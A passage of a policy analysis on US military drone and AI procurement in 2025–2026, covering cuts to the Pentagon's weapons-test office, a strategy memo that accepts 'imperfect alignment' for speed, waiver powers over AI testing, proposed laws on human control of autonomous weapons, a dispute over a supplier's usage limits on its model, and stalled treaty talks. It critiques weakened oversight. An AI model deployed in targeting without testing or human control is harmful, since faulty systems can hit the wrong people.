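The $3 billion is about 5% of the request but more than 13 times DAWG's budget for the year before. The Senate Appropriations Committee argues for steady annual increases in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, writing that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not bring progress.

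Their argument was about production and planning, but it applies to testing too. If DAWG received $55 billion in one year, it would have to choose what to buy based on whatever tests it had finished by then. With smaller sums each year, it could buy a few thousand drones, see how they perform and change the next order. Supporters of the larger request could answer that companies will not build big factories without big orders, and that factories take time to build. The Pentagon could partly address this concern by paying for factory capacity before it commits to a particular drone.

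### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for Autonomous Warfare Command, the new drone headquarters. More than three months earlier, Novelly's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) had already reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill would create a similar command under a four-star general.

Hegseth gave the job of setting it up to Project Agincourt, a small team under Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit. Hegseth took the name from the battle of 1415, in which, he said, an outnumbered English army beat the French with "a new technology — the longbow". But English armies had relied on the longbow for decades by then, including at Crécy in 1346. Agincourt better illustrates what skilled troops can do with many cheap, proven weapons,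 which is also a fair argument for drones.

According to Vincent, the team's memo of 30 November gave it until 4 December to send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create career paths for robotics specialists. The memo also requires the team to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by 31 December and send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command is due to start operating on 1 October.

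A headquarters can open on that date without any new drones being ready, so this deadline is less dangerous than one for delivering weapons. The new command could even help testing if its commander made one office responsible for checking that drones from different companies work together, a check Replicator's boats badly needed. But none of the milestones Vincent reports concerns testing. The proposed command would also have its own power to buy equipment, and its stated mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed forces. If its leaders want to show results in their first months, they will have a reason to field whatever is available by October.

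## The Pentagon's cuts to testing and review in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, while the Pentagon was trying to buy drones faster, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees its weapons tests to cut its civilian staff to 30. In January 2026 he set up a board that can waive many of the department's rules on AI, including those on testing. Neither order mentions a year when war might come. Hegseth presented the first as a way to cut waste and the second as a way to win a race. There is good evidence that the staff cuts weakened oversight, but little so far that either order got weapons to troops sooner.

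### Why Congress created the test office

In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent weapons-testing office that would report to both the defense secretary and Congress. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* traces the office to the failures of the M16 rifle and, later, the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The M16 jammed so badly in combat that, by one Marine's account, as many as half of a unit's rifles could fail in a fight. The Sergeant York became a costly embarrassment. Lawmakers had also come to believe that neither they nor the Pentagon's leaders were getting a clear account of how expensive weapons performed, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

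The services still run their own operational tests. For each programme on its oversight list, the office approves the test plan, checks that the service carried it out and evaluates the results. In 1986 Congress also gave it oversight of live-fire tests, in which testers shoot real weapons at a vehicle to see whether the crew would survive. James Burton, an Air Force colonel, had spent years trying to make the Army test the Bradley troop carrier this way, loaded with the fuel and ammunition it would carry in battle.

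The office cannot veto a weapon. Its main power is to report a weapon's faults to people outside the service that wants it. According to POGO, the law requires the office's report to reach Congress before full production begins, but the defense secretary may then go ahead even if the report lists serious faults, as happened with the F-35 fighter. CBS News described the office's power more broadly, reporting that no weapon can enter full production without its signoff.

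### The memo of 27 May 2025

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He said these slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, but did not list them. He limited the testing office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and gave it seven days to send dismissal notices. He put its senior civilian leaders on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to run it.

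Members of Congress were still asking for the review more than a year later. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Representative Donald Norcross of New Jersey wrote to Hegseth to ask which studies had supported the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They noted that the Pentagon had acknowledged that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was involved. The department cut more than 78,000 civilian jobs in 2025, about a tenth of the total. The law requires it to analyse the effects of such cuts before making them, but GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the department had not done so consistently.

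Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, about 80% of the office's budget of roughly $377 million. Abolishing 100 civilian posts would save only $25 million a year, even if each cost $250,000, so most of the saving had to come from contractors, whose support Hegseth also ended within seven days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) put the number of contractors at between 100 and 200.

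Many of them worked for IDA, the research institute that had supplied much of the office's technical analysis. IDA also kept the Pentagon's central store of raw test data. When its contract stopped, the remaining staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months, just as they were taking over their former colleagues' programmes.

### How many people the office lost

Published figures for the size of the cut range from about half to three-quarters, mainly because sources count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, only 106 of them filled. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians and 12 military.

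| What the figure counts | Before | Allowed by the memo | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts with someone in them | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilians, by the official's count | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Civilians and military together, by the official's count | 94 | 45 | 52% |

The claim that Hegseth halved the office comes from the last row. The gap between 106 and 82 civilians is harder to explain. The memo mentions civilians who worked in the office but belonged to the military services, and the official may have left them out. CBS News reported 118 civilian employees, which matches none of the other figures and may come from an earlier date.

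The office later recovered some of its staff. It had 45 civilian posts by September 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That is a little over a third of the 126 it had been authorised.

### What the auditors found

Congress asked its auditors at GAO to examine the reorganisation. They spent six months comparing staff records from before and after the memo, interviewing officials and reviewing documents from IDA, and published *Weapon Systems Testing* on 30 June 2026. They did not test any weapons or count the faults that the office had missed, so the audit is strong evidence about how much work the office can do, but weaker evidence about how the cuts have affected troops.

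The office relies on action officers, who each follow particular weapons programmes. They told the auditors that they now had to cover more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They particularly lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which is a serious gap because autonomous drones are likely to face jamming.

The cuts also reduced the office's standing. Its deputy directors had held a rank roughly equal to a two-star general's, which helped when they disagreed with the services. After the reorganisation, lower-ranking action officers did those jobs in addition to their own. The director told the auditors that he was trying to create more senior posts for them.

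As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the rapid prototyping pathway, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in the 2024 financial year to expand this oversight. Action officers worried that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The published figures do not show how many of these efforts the office oversaw before the cuts, so the low share may predate them. The law does not explicitly require the office to oversee these efforts, and the auditors suggested that Congress consider whether to require it.

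The GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case of this happening. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. That is possible, since the services still do their own tests. But Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could carry out all its legal duties, which include an annual report that ran to 498 pages for 2024.

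Congress responded in the 2026 defence act by requiring the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. In a separate spending law, it gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had still not delivered that report in May 2026.

### Why the oversight list shrank

The office's list of programmes fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. The office gave the auditors several reasons besides a lack of staff: some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight.

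These reasons probably do not explain the whole drop. Programmes finish testing and get cancelled every year, yet the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes in the previous four years. Much of the drop also came in a single revision in August 2025, about ten weeks after Hegseth's memo. Senator Warren's office (2025) counted 94 programmes removed, worth at least $74.5 billion. POGO reported a drop from 251 to 152, but it counted only programmes marked for operational testing. A year later, Warren and Norcross were still asking how much of the drop was due to staffing.

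The Army's new rifle, the XM7, lost its operational-test oversight but kept its live-fire oversight. The office's latest annual report had found that the rifle, with its computerised sight, was unlikely to get through a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. A new Army assault aircraft, meant to replace some Black Hawk helicopters, also lost its operational-test oversight, just as the Army was trying to introduce it sooner and the programme's managers came under more pressure to hurry.

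A programme that leaves the list can still undergo thorough testing, but the service that wants the weapon then judges the results without an independent check. Outsiders also find it harder to follow the testing. POGO (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this would strengthen "operational security".

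The law already lets the office put sensitive findings in a classified version if it also gives Congress an unclassified one. These reports were the unclassified versions. An enemy could learn something from a recent report on an American weapon's weaknesses, but can hardly learn much now from reports from the early 2000s, such as those that described the Patriot missile's test failures before the Iraq war. POGO found that the files were still at their old addresses in mid-August and published its own links to them.

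### The acquisition overhaul of November 2025

On 7 November 2025 Hegseth announced a wider change in how the Pentagon buys weapons. He renamed the process the Warfighting Acquisition System and replaced the officials who managed groups of programmes with "portfolio acquisition executives". PBS News' *Hegseth outlines new weapons buying priorities in remarks at National War College* (2025) reports that the Pentagon would favour products that companies could make and deliver quickly over advanced and complex ones. The Pentagon would also keep several companies competing on a project for longer and create a Wartime Production Unit to increase output, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth* (2025).

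Hegseth summarized the reasoning: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that the Pentagon wastes money on something that does not work, and operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die because they lack what they need. This trade makes sense when a failed purchase costs only money.

Acquisition risk and operational risk are harder to separate once a weapon is in service. If testers miss a fault, the first becomes the second, because troops may discover the fault in combat. This nearly happened with the Polaris warheads of the 1960s, many of which would have been duds. Keeping several companies in competition offers some protection, because the Pentagon can switch suppliers if one weapon fails, but only after someone finds the failure.

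### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI in a strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

He did not define alignment, but he probably meant it in the usual AI research sense, that a system does what its makers or users intend. If so, he was telling staff to accept some systems that misbehave rather than fall behind. He did not estimate either risk or distinguish between a chatbot that garbles a summary and software that recommends the wrong target, although delay is much easier to justify for the targeting software.

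A later passage tells staff to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring, among other things. It is unclear whether this would mean more testing or less. Taken literally, a blocker to testing is an obstacle such as a shortage of test ranges, and removing it would produce more tests. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself such a policy. Hegseth's speech that month does not settle the matter. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him as saying that barriers to testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks".

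The memo requires officials to track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and these figures will largely decide which projects get money. The public text does not require figures on how often the systems fail. A project leader who spends an extra month looking for faults will therefore score worse on speed and get no score for finding them. The memo does include some work that could help testers, notably Ender's Foundry, a project to build better AI simulations.

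Hegseth also ordered the department's AI office to arrange with companies for their newest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The order mostly concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, rather than the small classifiers that drones use to recognise tanks. But another of the memo's projects would use AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), American commanders used an AI system to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Even if a person approves every strike, the quality of such a list affects whom the weapons hit.

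Thirty days is enough for some kinds of testing. A computer can run thousands of cases in a month, enough to demonstrate 99.9% reliability by the formula used earlier for the imaginary drone, if the cases resemble real use. Testers would find it much harder in that time to prepare realistic cases for an unfamiliar mission, or to learn whether tired staff officers notice the model's errors. They could start earlier if companies gave them models before release.

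Kane and Chaudhry think that compressing the evaluation could defeat its own purpose. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, its users may learn to distrust it and stop using it.

### What the waiver board can and cannot waive

The January memo also created the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and is overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules set by the Pentagon rather than by Congress, and refer other obstacles to more senior officials. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo does not mention any compensating controls. For example, a programme that receives a waiver does not have to limit where troops use the system or complete the missing test later.

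The board cannot waive a statute, so a major weapons programme must still complete its operational tests, and the test office must still report on them, before full production. The board also cannot cancel live-fire testing where the law requires it, end the office's annual report to Congress, or release American forces from the law of war.

These limits do little to protect people from a faulty cheap drone, which can fall outside the testing law. For most programmes outside that law, the Pentagon sets its own rules on testing AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) lists the documents such a programme has to follow. The main one on testing is a 2020 department instruction, and the detailed advice on testing AI is in 2024 guidance. The board could waive any part of these that does not simply repeat a statute.

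Some programmes may not even need a waiver. Lugo and Davis of Purdue University took an imaginary AI programme through the planning steps of the Pentagon's pathway for buying software. They found that the main instructions gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model or what to do if its performance drifted. Supplementary documents covered some of these points, but each programme office had to work out how to apply the advice. An office in a hurry could meet the core requirements while doing little about retraining or drift.

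It is less clear whether the board can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The directive is Pentagon policy, so the memo's wording seems to cover it. But the directive reserves that waiver for the deputy secretary, and the memo does not resolve this apparent conflict. There appears to be no public list of the waivers the board has granted, so outsiders cannot tell how it has interpreted its powers.

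The Pentagon also has few people to take over the work of checking AI. In 2022 it put an office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 that office had filled only three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 made the reliability and control of AI one of its four main aims, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it assigned no office or money to this work.

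### The counter-drone memo

In November 2026 Hegseth also sought to reduce delays in using weapons that bring down drones. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a five-page memo dated 5 November. Officials whose requests to use these weapons are delayed or refused must record this as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work.

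A record of delays corrects a bias in how large organisations treat risk, because it lets commanders see the harm caused by slow approvals. An official may face an inquiry for approving a jammer that then disrupts a civilian airport, but usually not for taking six months to approve the jammer while drones keep flying over a base.

But the parts of the memo that Vincent describes do not mention a matching record of approvals that went wrong. If officials have to account only for their refusals, they have a reason to approve too easily. The danger is greatest for weapons that could hit a crewed aircraft, as Patriot missiles did twice in 2003. Directive 3000.09 also exempts supervised base defences from senior review, so there may be no later check at that level.

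The memo keeps legal review. Commands must send completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. An earlier version gave a deputy general counsel a role in coordinating a review before fielding, but the corrected copy removed that role. The Pentagon did not immediately say why. The change may only reflect a reorganisation of its lawyers.

### A race without a finishing date

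None of these four orders is known to rest on a threat date, and their reasons for speed differ.

| Order | Reason given for speed | Year when war might come |
|---|---|---|
| Test office memo, May 2025 | Less waste and faster delivery to troops | None |
| Acquisition overhaul, November 2025 | A "wartime footing" | None reported |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | A race with adversaries | None |
| Counter-drone memo, November 2026 | Drones already over American bases | None reported |

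Hegseth came closest to giving a date for war in the November 2025 speech. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon, recalls him saying that Americans' actions would determine whether they were living in 1939 or 1981. Presumably he meant the year the Second World War began and the year Ronald Reagan began a military build-up that ended without a world war. In that remark, he warned that war could be close but did not predict when.

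China's 2027 goal may still have influenced these decisions. The AI strategy has classified annexes, and people familiar with the Pentagon's drone group linked its 2027 deadline to a possible war in the Pacific. But no public evidence shows that the date caused the cuts to the test office. Those cuts came while the department was reducing its civilian workforce by a tenth, and they look more like part of that effort.

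An open-ended race can weaken safeguards for longer than a fixed threat date can. In 1954 the Air Force replaced its emergency hydrogen bombs within the year, because everyone understood them as a stopgap. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future". If that race is the reason for waiving a test, there is no obvious point at which to reinstate it. Congress or the Pentagon could make each waiver expire after a fixed period.

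Unlike a fixed date for expected war, a race gives a programme manager no single day by which a weapon has to be ready, so a few more weeks of testing should be easier to defend. The AI strategy largely removes this advantage by setting short deadlines. It required the leaders of its seven main projects to hold their first demonstrations within six months, by early July 2026.

### The case for less review

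Reformers point out that delay also has victims, who rarely appear in reports. If a drone kills a soldier because a useful jammer was still awaiting approval, investigators will look at the drone but may never look at the approval. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the Pentagon built its purchasing system for a time when the United States had a clear technological lead and the main dangers were spending too much and moving faster than the services could absorb. The article argues that falling behind is now a far greater danger, because China is rapidly producing missiles, ships and drones.

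In *The Last Supper Is Over*, Sankar (2026) blames delays on thousands of internal rules that no law requires. He says that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Pentagon took 18 months to approve OpenAI's models even for unclassified work. By then, newer models would have replaced the ones that officials had begun to examine. He praises the Barrier Removal Board because it can say no to the bureaucracy, unlike most oversight bodies, which say no to the people building things. Sankar's company, Palantir, stands to gain from faster purchases, but Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, also think the removal of many such barriers was long overdue.

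These arguments are stronger against slow paperwork than against testing. Sankar's example is about permission to use office software, and the long delay in buying blast-resistant trucks for Iraq came before any test could have held them up.

Testing could be faster. According to Warren and Norcross's letter, the GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's testing policies often left out good practices, such as involving testers early in a project. Early involvement can save time and money because engineers can fix faults while the design is still easy to change, but it requires testers with the time and knowledge to take part. Warren and Norcross write that by August 2026 the Pentagon and the services had not addressed any of the GAO's 13 recommendations.

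### Whether anything arrived sooner

The GAO found that reorganising the test office had streamlined some processes, but it did not measure whether weapons reached troops earlier. The clearest sign of faster work is in AI. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose advanced models could run on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This fits the January strategy, but it also followed a dispute with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted to place on use of its Claude model. That dispute gave the Pentagon a strong reason to find other suppliers even without the strategy.

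The strategy's own projects are less encouraging. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the projects' first demonstrations and had said nothing about their progress. The LUCAS attack drone reached the Middle East quickly, but it arrived in November 2025, before the waiver board existed.

The staff cuts could even slow some weapons down, because the test office must still approve test plans for major programmes and now has fewer people to read them. A programme manager who has done everything on time may have to wait for an action officer who is covering twice as many programmes and is new to the subject. No public figures show whether this is happening.

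## Attempts to put limits on autonomous weapons into law

The Pentagon can relax most of its rules on autonomous weapons because it wrote them. In 2026 a Senate committee, an AI company and more than 100 governments each tried to set limits that a defence ministry could not lift on its own. By late November there were no reports that the committee's text had become law, a court had upheld the Pentagon's sanction against the company, and the governments had failed to start negotiating a treaty.

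### What the Senate committee approved

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence policy act for 2027. Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would put rules for autonomous weapons into permanent law. According to the Arms Control Association, the section largely follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier. It also takes substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

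The first duty repeats Directive 3000.09's call for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never had a clear definition. The committee tried to define it by sorting weapons into two levels. Level 1 covers weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk to life, and Level 2 covers those whose failure would pose a moderate or high risk. But these levels measure the danger of a failure, and the definition doesn't specify what a person must do at either level. The bill also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That makes it harder to blame the software for a bad strike, but it doesn't specify how much a commander must know before launching.

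The duties on supervision are more concrete. Operators must be able to watch over the weapon during its mission, stop it at any stage, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. These duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and each applies only "when appropriate given system design". The imaginary loitering munition from earlier hunts for tanks and finishes its attack alone when the enemy jams its radio link. Its maker could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a drone designed to work without a link, in which case the weapon that most needs a means of stopping it might not be required to have one.

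The weapon must also keep records of its target data, its decision logic and its operators' actions, so that investigators can check whether an attack followed the rules. The imaginary drone would destroy its records on impact unless it had sent them back. Operators would need regular tests of how well they identify targets by hand, and a way to report an unreliable weapon without fear of punishment.

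The bill's testing requirements go well beyond current law. The director of the Pentagon's test office, or someone the director designates, would have to ensure that each weapon works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries". This would apply however the Pentagon bought the weapon and whether or not the office already oversaw it, so it would cover cheap autonomous drones that now fall outside the testing law. A Level 2 drone would have to meet all 12 testing requirements, including a search for unexpected behaviour and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram it.

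The test office would have trouble doing this work. It has lost most of its civilian staff, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The director would probably have to rely heavily on designees. If those people worked for the service that wanted the drone, the check would have little real independence.

The bill would also create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, modelled on the systems airlines and pilots use to report safety problems. Units would have to report any case in which software selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. The repository would make problems harder to overlook, but repairs would still need funding. It might not have prevented the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, because the Army already knew about Patriot's identification problems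 and had not fixed them.

Finally, the Pentagon could not use AI or autonomy to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, unless another statute allowed it. A bipartisan group in Congress had sought a similar ban in 2023. In a separate bill on 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee did not include one.

### From policy to statute

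The bill turns much of Directive 3000.09 into law, but it also changes the review.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who approves | Three senior officials each time | One under secretary or another designated official, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| How long approval lasts | Until a substantial change | Three years |
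| Waiver for urgent need | The deputy secretary can grant one | None in the review provisions |
| Who can change the rules | The Pentagon | Congress |

The three-year limit is an improvement. A drone approved in early 2027 would need a new review by early 2030, and older weapons without a valid approval would also have to go through the process. But a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would count as approved too, which leaves as much room for judgment about software updates as the directive does.

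Changing who gives approval is a step backwards. The decision would fall by default to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the Barrier Removal Board and so would be responsible both for removing obstacles and for deciding whether to impose this one.

Removing the waiver would matter most when a delivery date is close. Unless another provision allowed it, the deputy secretary could no longer skip the review by citing an urgent military need. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), the Coons-Reed bill, would have let the under secretary waive the updated legal review before fielding in response to a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The committee left that clause out of its review provisions. Supporters of faster fielding can fairly object that if troops under attack needed a drone still waiting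 for review, officials might have to choose between breaking the law and leaving the troops without the drone.

The exemptions would prevent some of these cases. The bill exempts supervised weapons that stop sudden or massed attacks by hitting objects rather than people, and it drops the directive's condition that such weapons be protecting a base, a crewed vehicle or a ship. Patriot would qualify. Exempt weapons would skip both the bill's review and its testing requirement, though a major programme like Patriot would still have to follow the ordinary testing law.

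The committee also exempted weapons that home in on a target a person has individually chosen, as long as the software does not pick among possible targets. Coons and Reed had proposed a different exemption. Theirs would have let the defense secretary clear a weapon that no human continuously monitors if a review found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defense committee in Congress objected within 30 days. This exemption would have rewarded good test results, because a service would have needed them to make the comparison.

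O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that Kelly's provision would effectively override President Trump's June order to update the directive, because it would block the removal of people from the "kill chain", the steps that lead to a strike. This reading is generous, because a statute would stop the Pentagon from abolishing the review by rewriting its own policy but would not guarantee that a person approves each attack.

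### "Maximize uses"

The same section would make it official policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The Coons-Reed version pairs this with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". A programme manager with a delivery date to meet and a tester who wanted another month could both cite that version in support of their case.

Other parts of the bill also encourage faster fielding. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the committee wants the Pentagon to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed". A committee staffer told the outlet that the bill's drone command would have "some test and evaluation authorities". Involving users in testing can expose faults that engineers miss, but it would also give a commander judged on how many drones are in service some say over how well they must perform before they are fielded.

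According to DeSilver's *Senate seeks to expand, restrict AI use with Department of Defense*, Coons and Reed wanted a framework to guide rapid adoption of AI, not to prevent it, so none of this contradicts their aim.

### The House text and the rival bills

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the defence act on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House plan would require the Pentagon to establish or revise guidelines for AI that supports or influences decisions on the use of force.

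The House plan deals directly with software that recommends targets to people, which makes it broader than the Senate's review of weapons. But it is also weaker, because the Pentagon would write the guidelines and could later loosen them.

Several members of Congress proposed stricter rules. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones if they use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets. It also calls for individuals to be accountable for each system. Senator Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) would let the defense secretary designate "high-consequence" uses of AI, including autonomous weapons and intelligence support for lethal targeting.

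On 17 July two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of these weapons, but would exempt missile defence. Because of the "or", oversight alone might be enough, and a person watching a hundred drones at once could claim to be overseeing all of them.

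The bill's other requirement is much tougher. For five years after becoming law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would require a commander or operator to check each target against a source or data not generated exclusively by AI. The imaginary drone could hardly comply in its autonomous mode, since nobody knows which tank it will find until it finds one. In practice, the rule might ban such weapons until the early 2030s.

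Even that check would depend on the quality of the second source. On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, quoted by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, blames old information that still listed the school as part of a military compound. An analyst who followed the rule but confirmed the target from an equally old map would have missed the error.

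The Senate committee voted 18 to 9 to send its bill to the full Senate. Kelly voted against it, even though it contained his own provision, because he objected to its cost and to the war with Iran. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee still cited the defence act by its Senate bill number, which suggests that Congress had not yet finished it. Negotiators from the two chambers normally have to agree on a single text before the president can sign it, so they could still weaken or drop section 1647. If they do not finish before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill dies and its supporters must start again.

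### What Congress already hears about

Earlier defence acts require the Pentagon to give lawmakers some information about these weapons. Section 251 of the act for 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, so those committees should know if officials have revised the directive without publishing the revision. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, through the end of 2029, on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves or deploys. LawAI, a research group, lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable AI provisions of the act for 2026.

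The Senate text would add a report, due each January until 2037, on how the Pentagon is running the new review. Reports like these usually arrive too late to stop a particular weapon, but they can make an official think harder about a waiver because someone outside the department may ask about it later. The public learns less from them because much of the detail can stay classified.

### Limits set by a supplier

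A company that sells AI can also set limits by prohibiting certain uses of its product. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 tried to end this for military contracts. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the strategy favours models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. The strategy also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

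A company that accepts this clause cannot forbid a use that the law allows. No American statute bans autonomous weapons as such, so using a company's model in one could be lawful as long as troops obeyed the law of war. The directive would still apply, but the Pentagon controls it. If Congress passed the Senate text, fewer uses would be lawful, and a company would no longer need its own rule against autonomous nuclear launch.

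Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Anthropic did not refuse all military work. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that American forces used Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January and on the first day of the war with Iran.

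The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. The Pentagon's main argument was that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This concern is serious because a rifle maker has no control over a rifle after selling it, but an AI company may keep updating its model and can train it to refuse some requests. Commanders who relied on such a model could lose its help in the middle of an operation the company disliked. There is also a democratic case for the government's position, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company.

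In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the government's security argument, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Both rulings can stand because the designations rest on different laws. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

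The security argument also supports more testing, since a supplier's changes can make earlier test results out of date even if the supplier means no harm. The January strategy's 30-day target for new models would make such changes more frequent.

Even a victory for Anthropic would limit autonomous weapons only modestly. The Pentagon has already cleared other suppliers for its classified networks, and the small classifiers in many drones do not use Claude. The dispute may matter more for its effect on Congress. According to DeSilver, Coons said the Coons-Reed bill followed Pentagon attempts to "blacklist" companies that insisted on safeguards.

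### The Geneva talks

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the target for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The main opportunity to meet that target came in November, at the Geneva review conference of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

Most states at the Geneva conference wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty, counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Later reports put the number above 100. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and wanted negotiations finished within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises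 the Guardian's reporting.

The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, as Russia did. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, reports that the United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty. China's position is less clear. In a 2022 paper for these talks, it proposed banning autonomous weapons that meet several criteria, one of which is that nobody can stop them after launch. That definition would exclude most of the weapons that armies are building.

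The talks ended on 21 November after an all-night session. The parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding. A group of experts will keep drafting the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should have legal force, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

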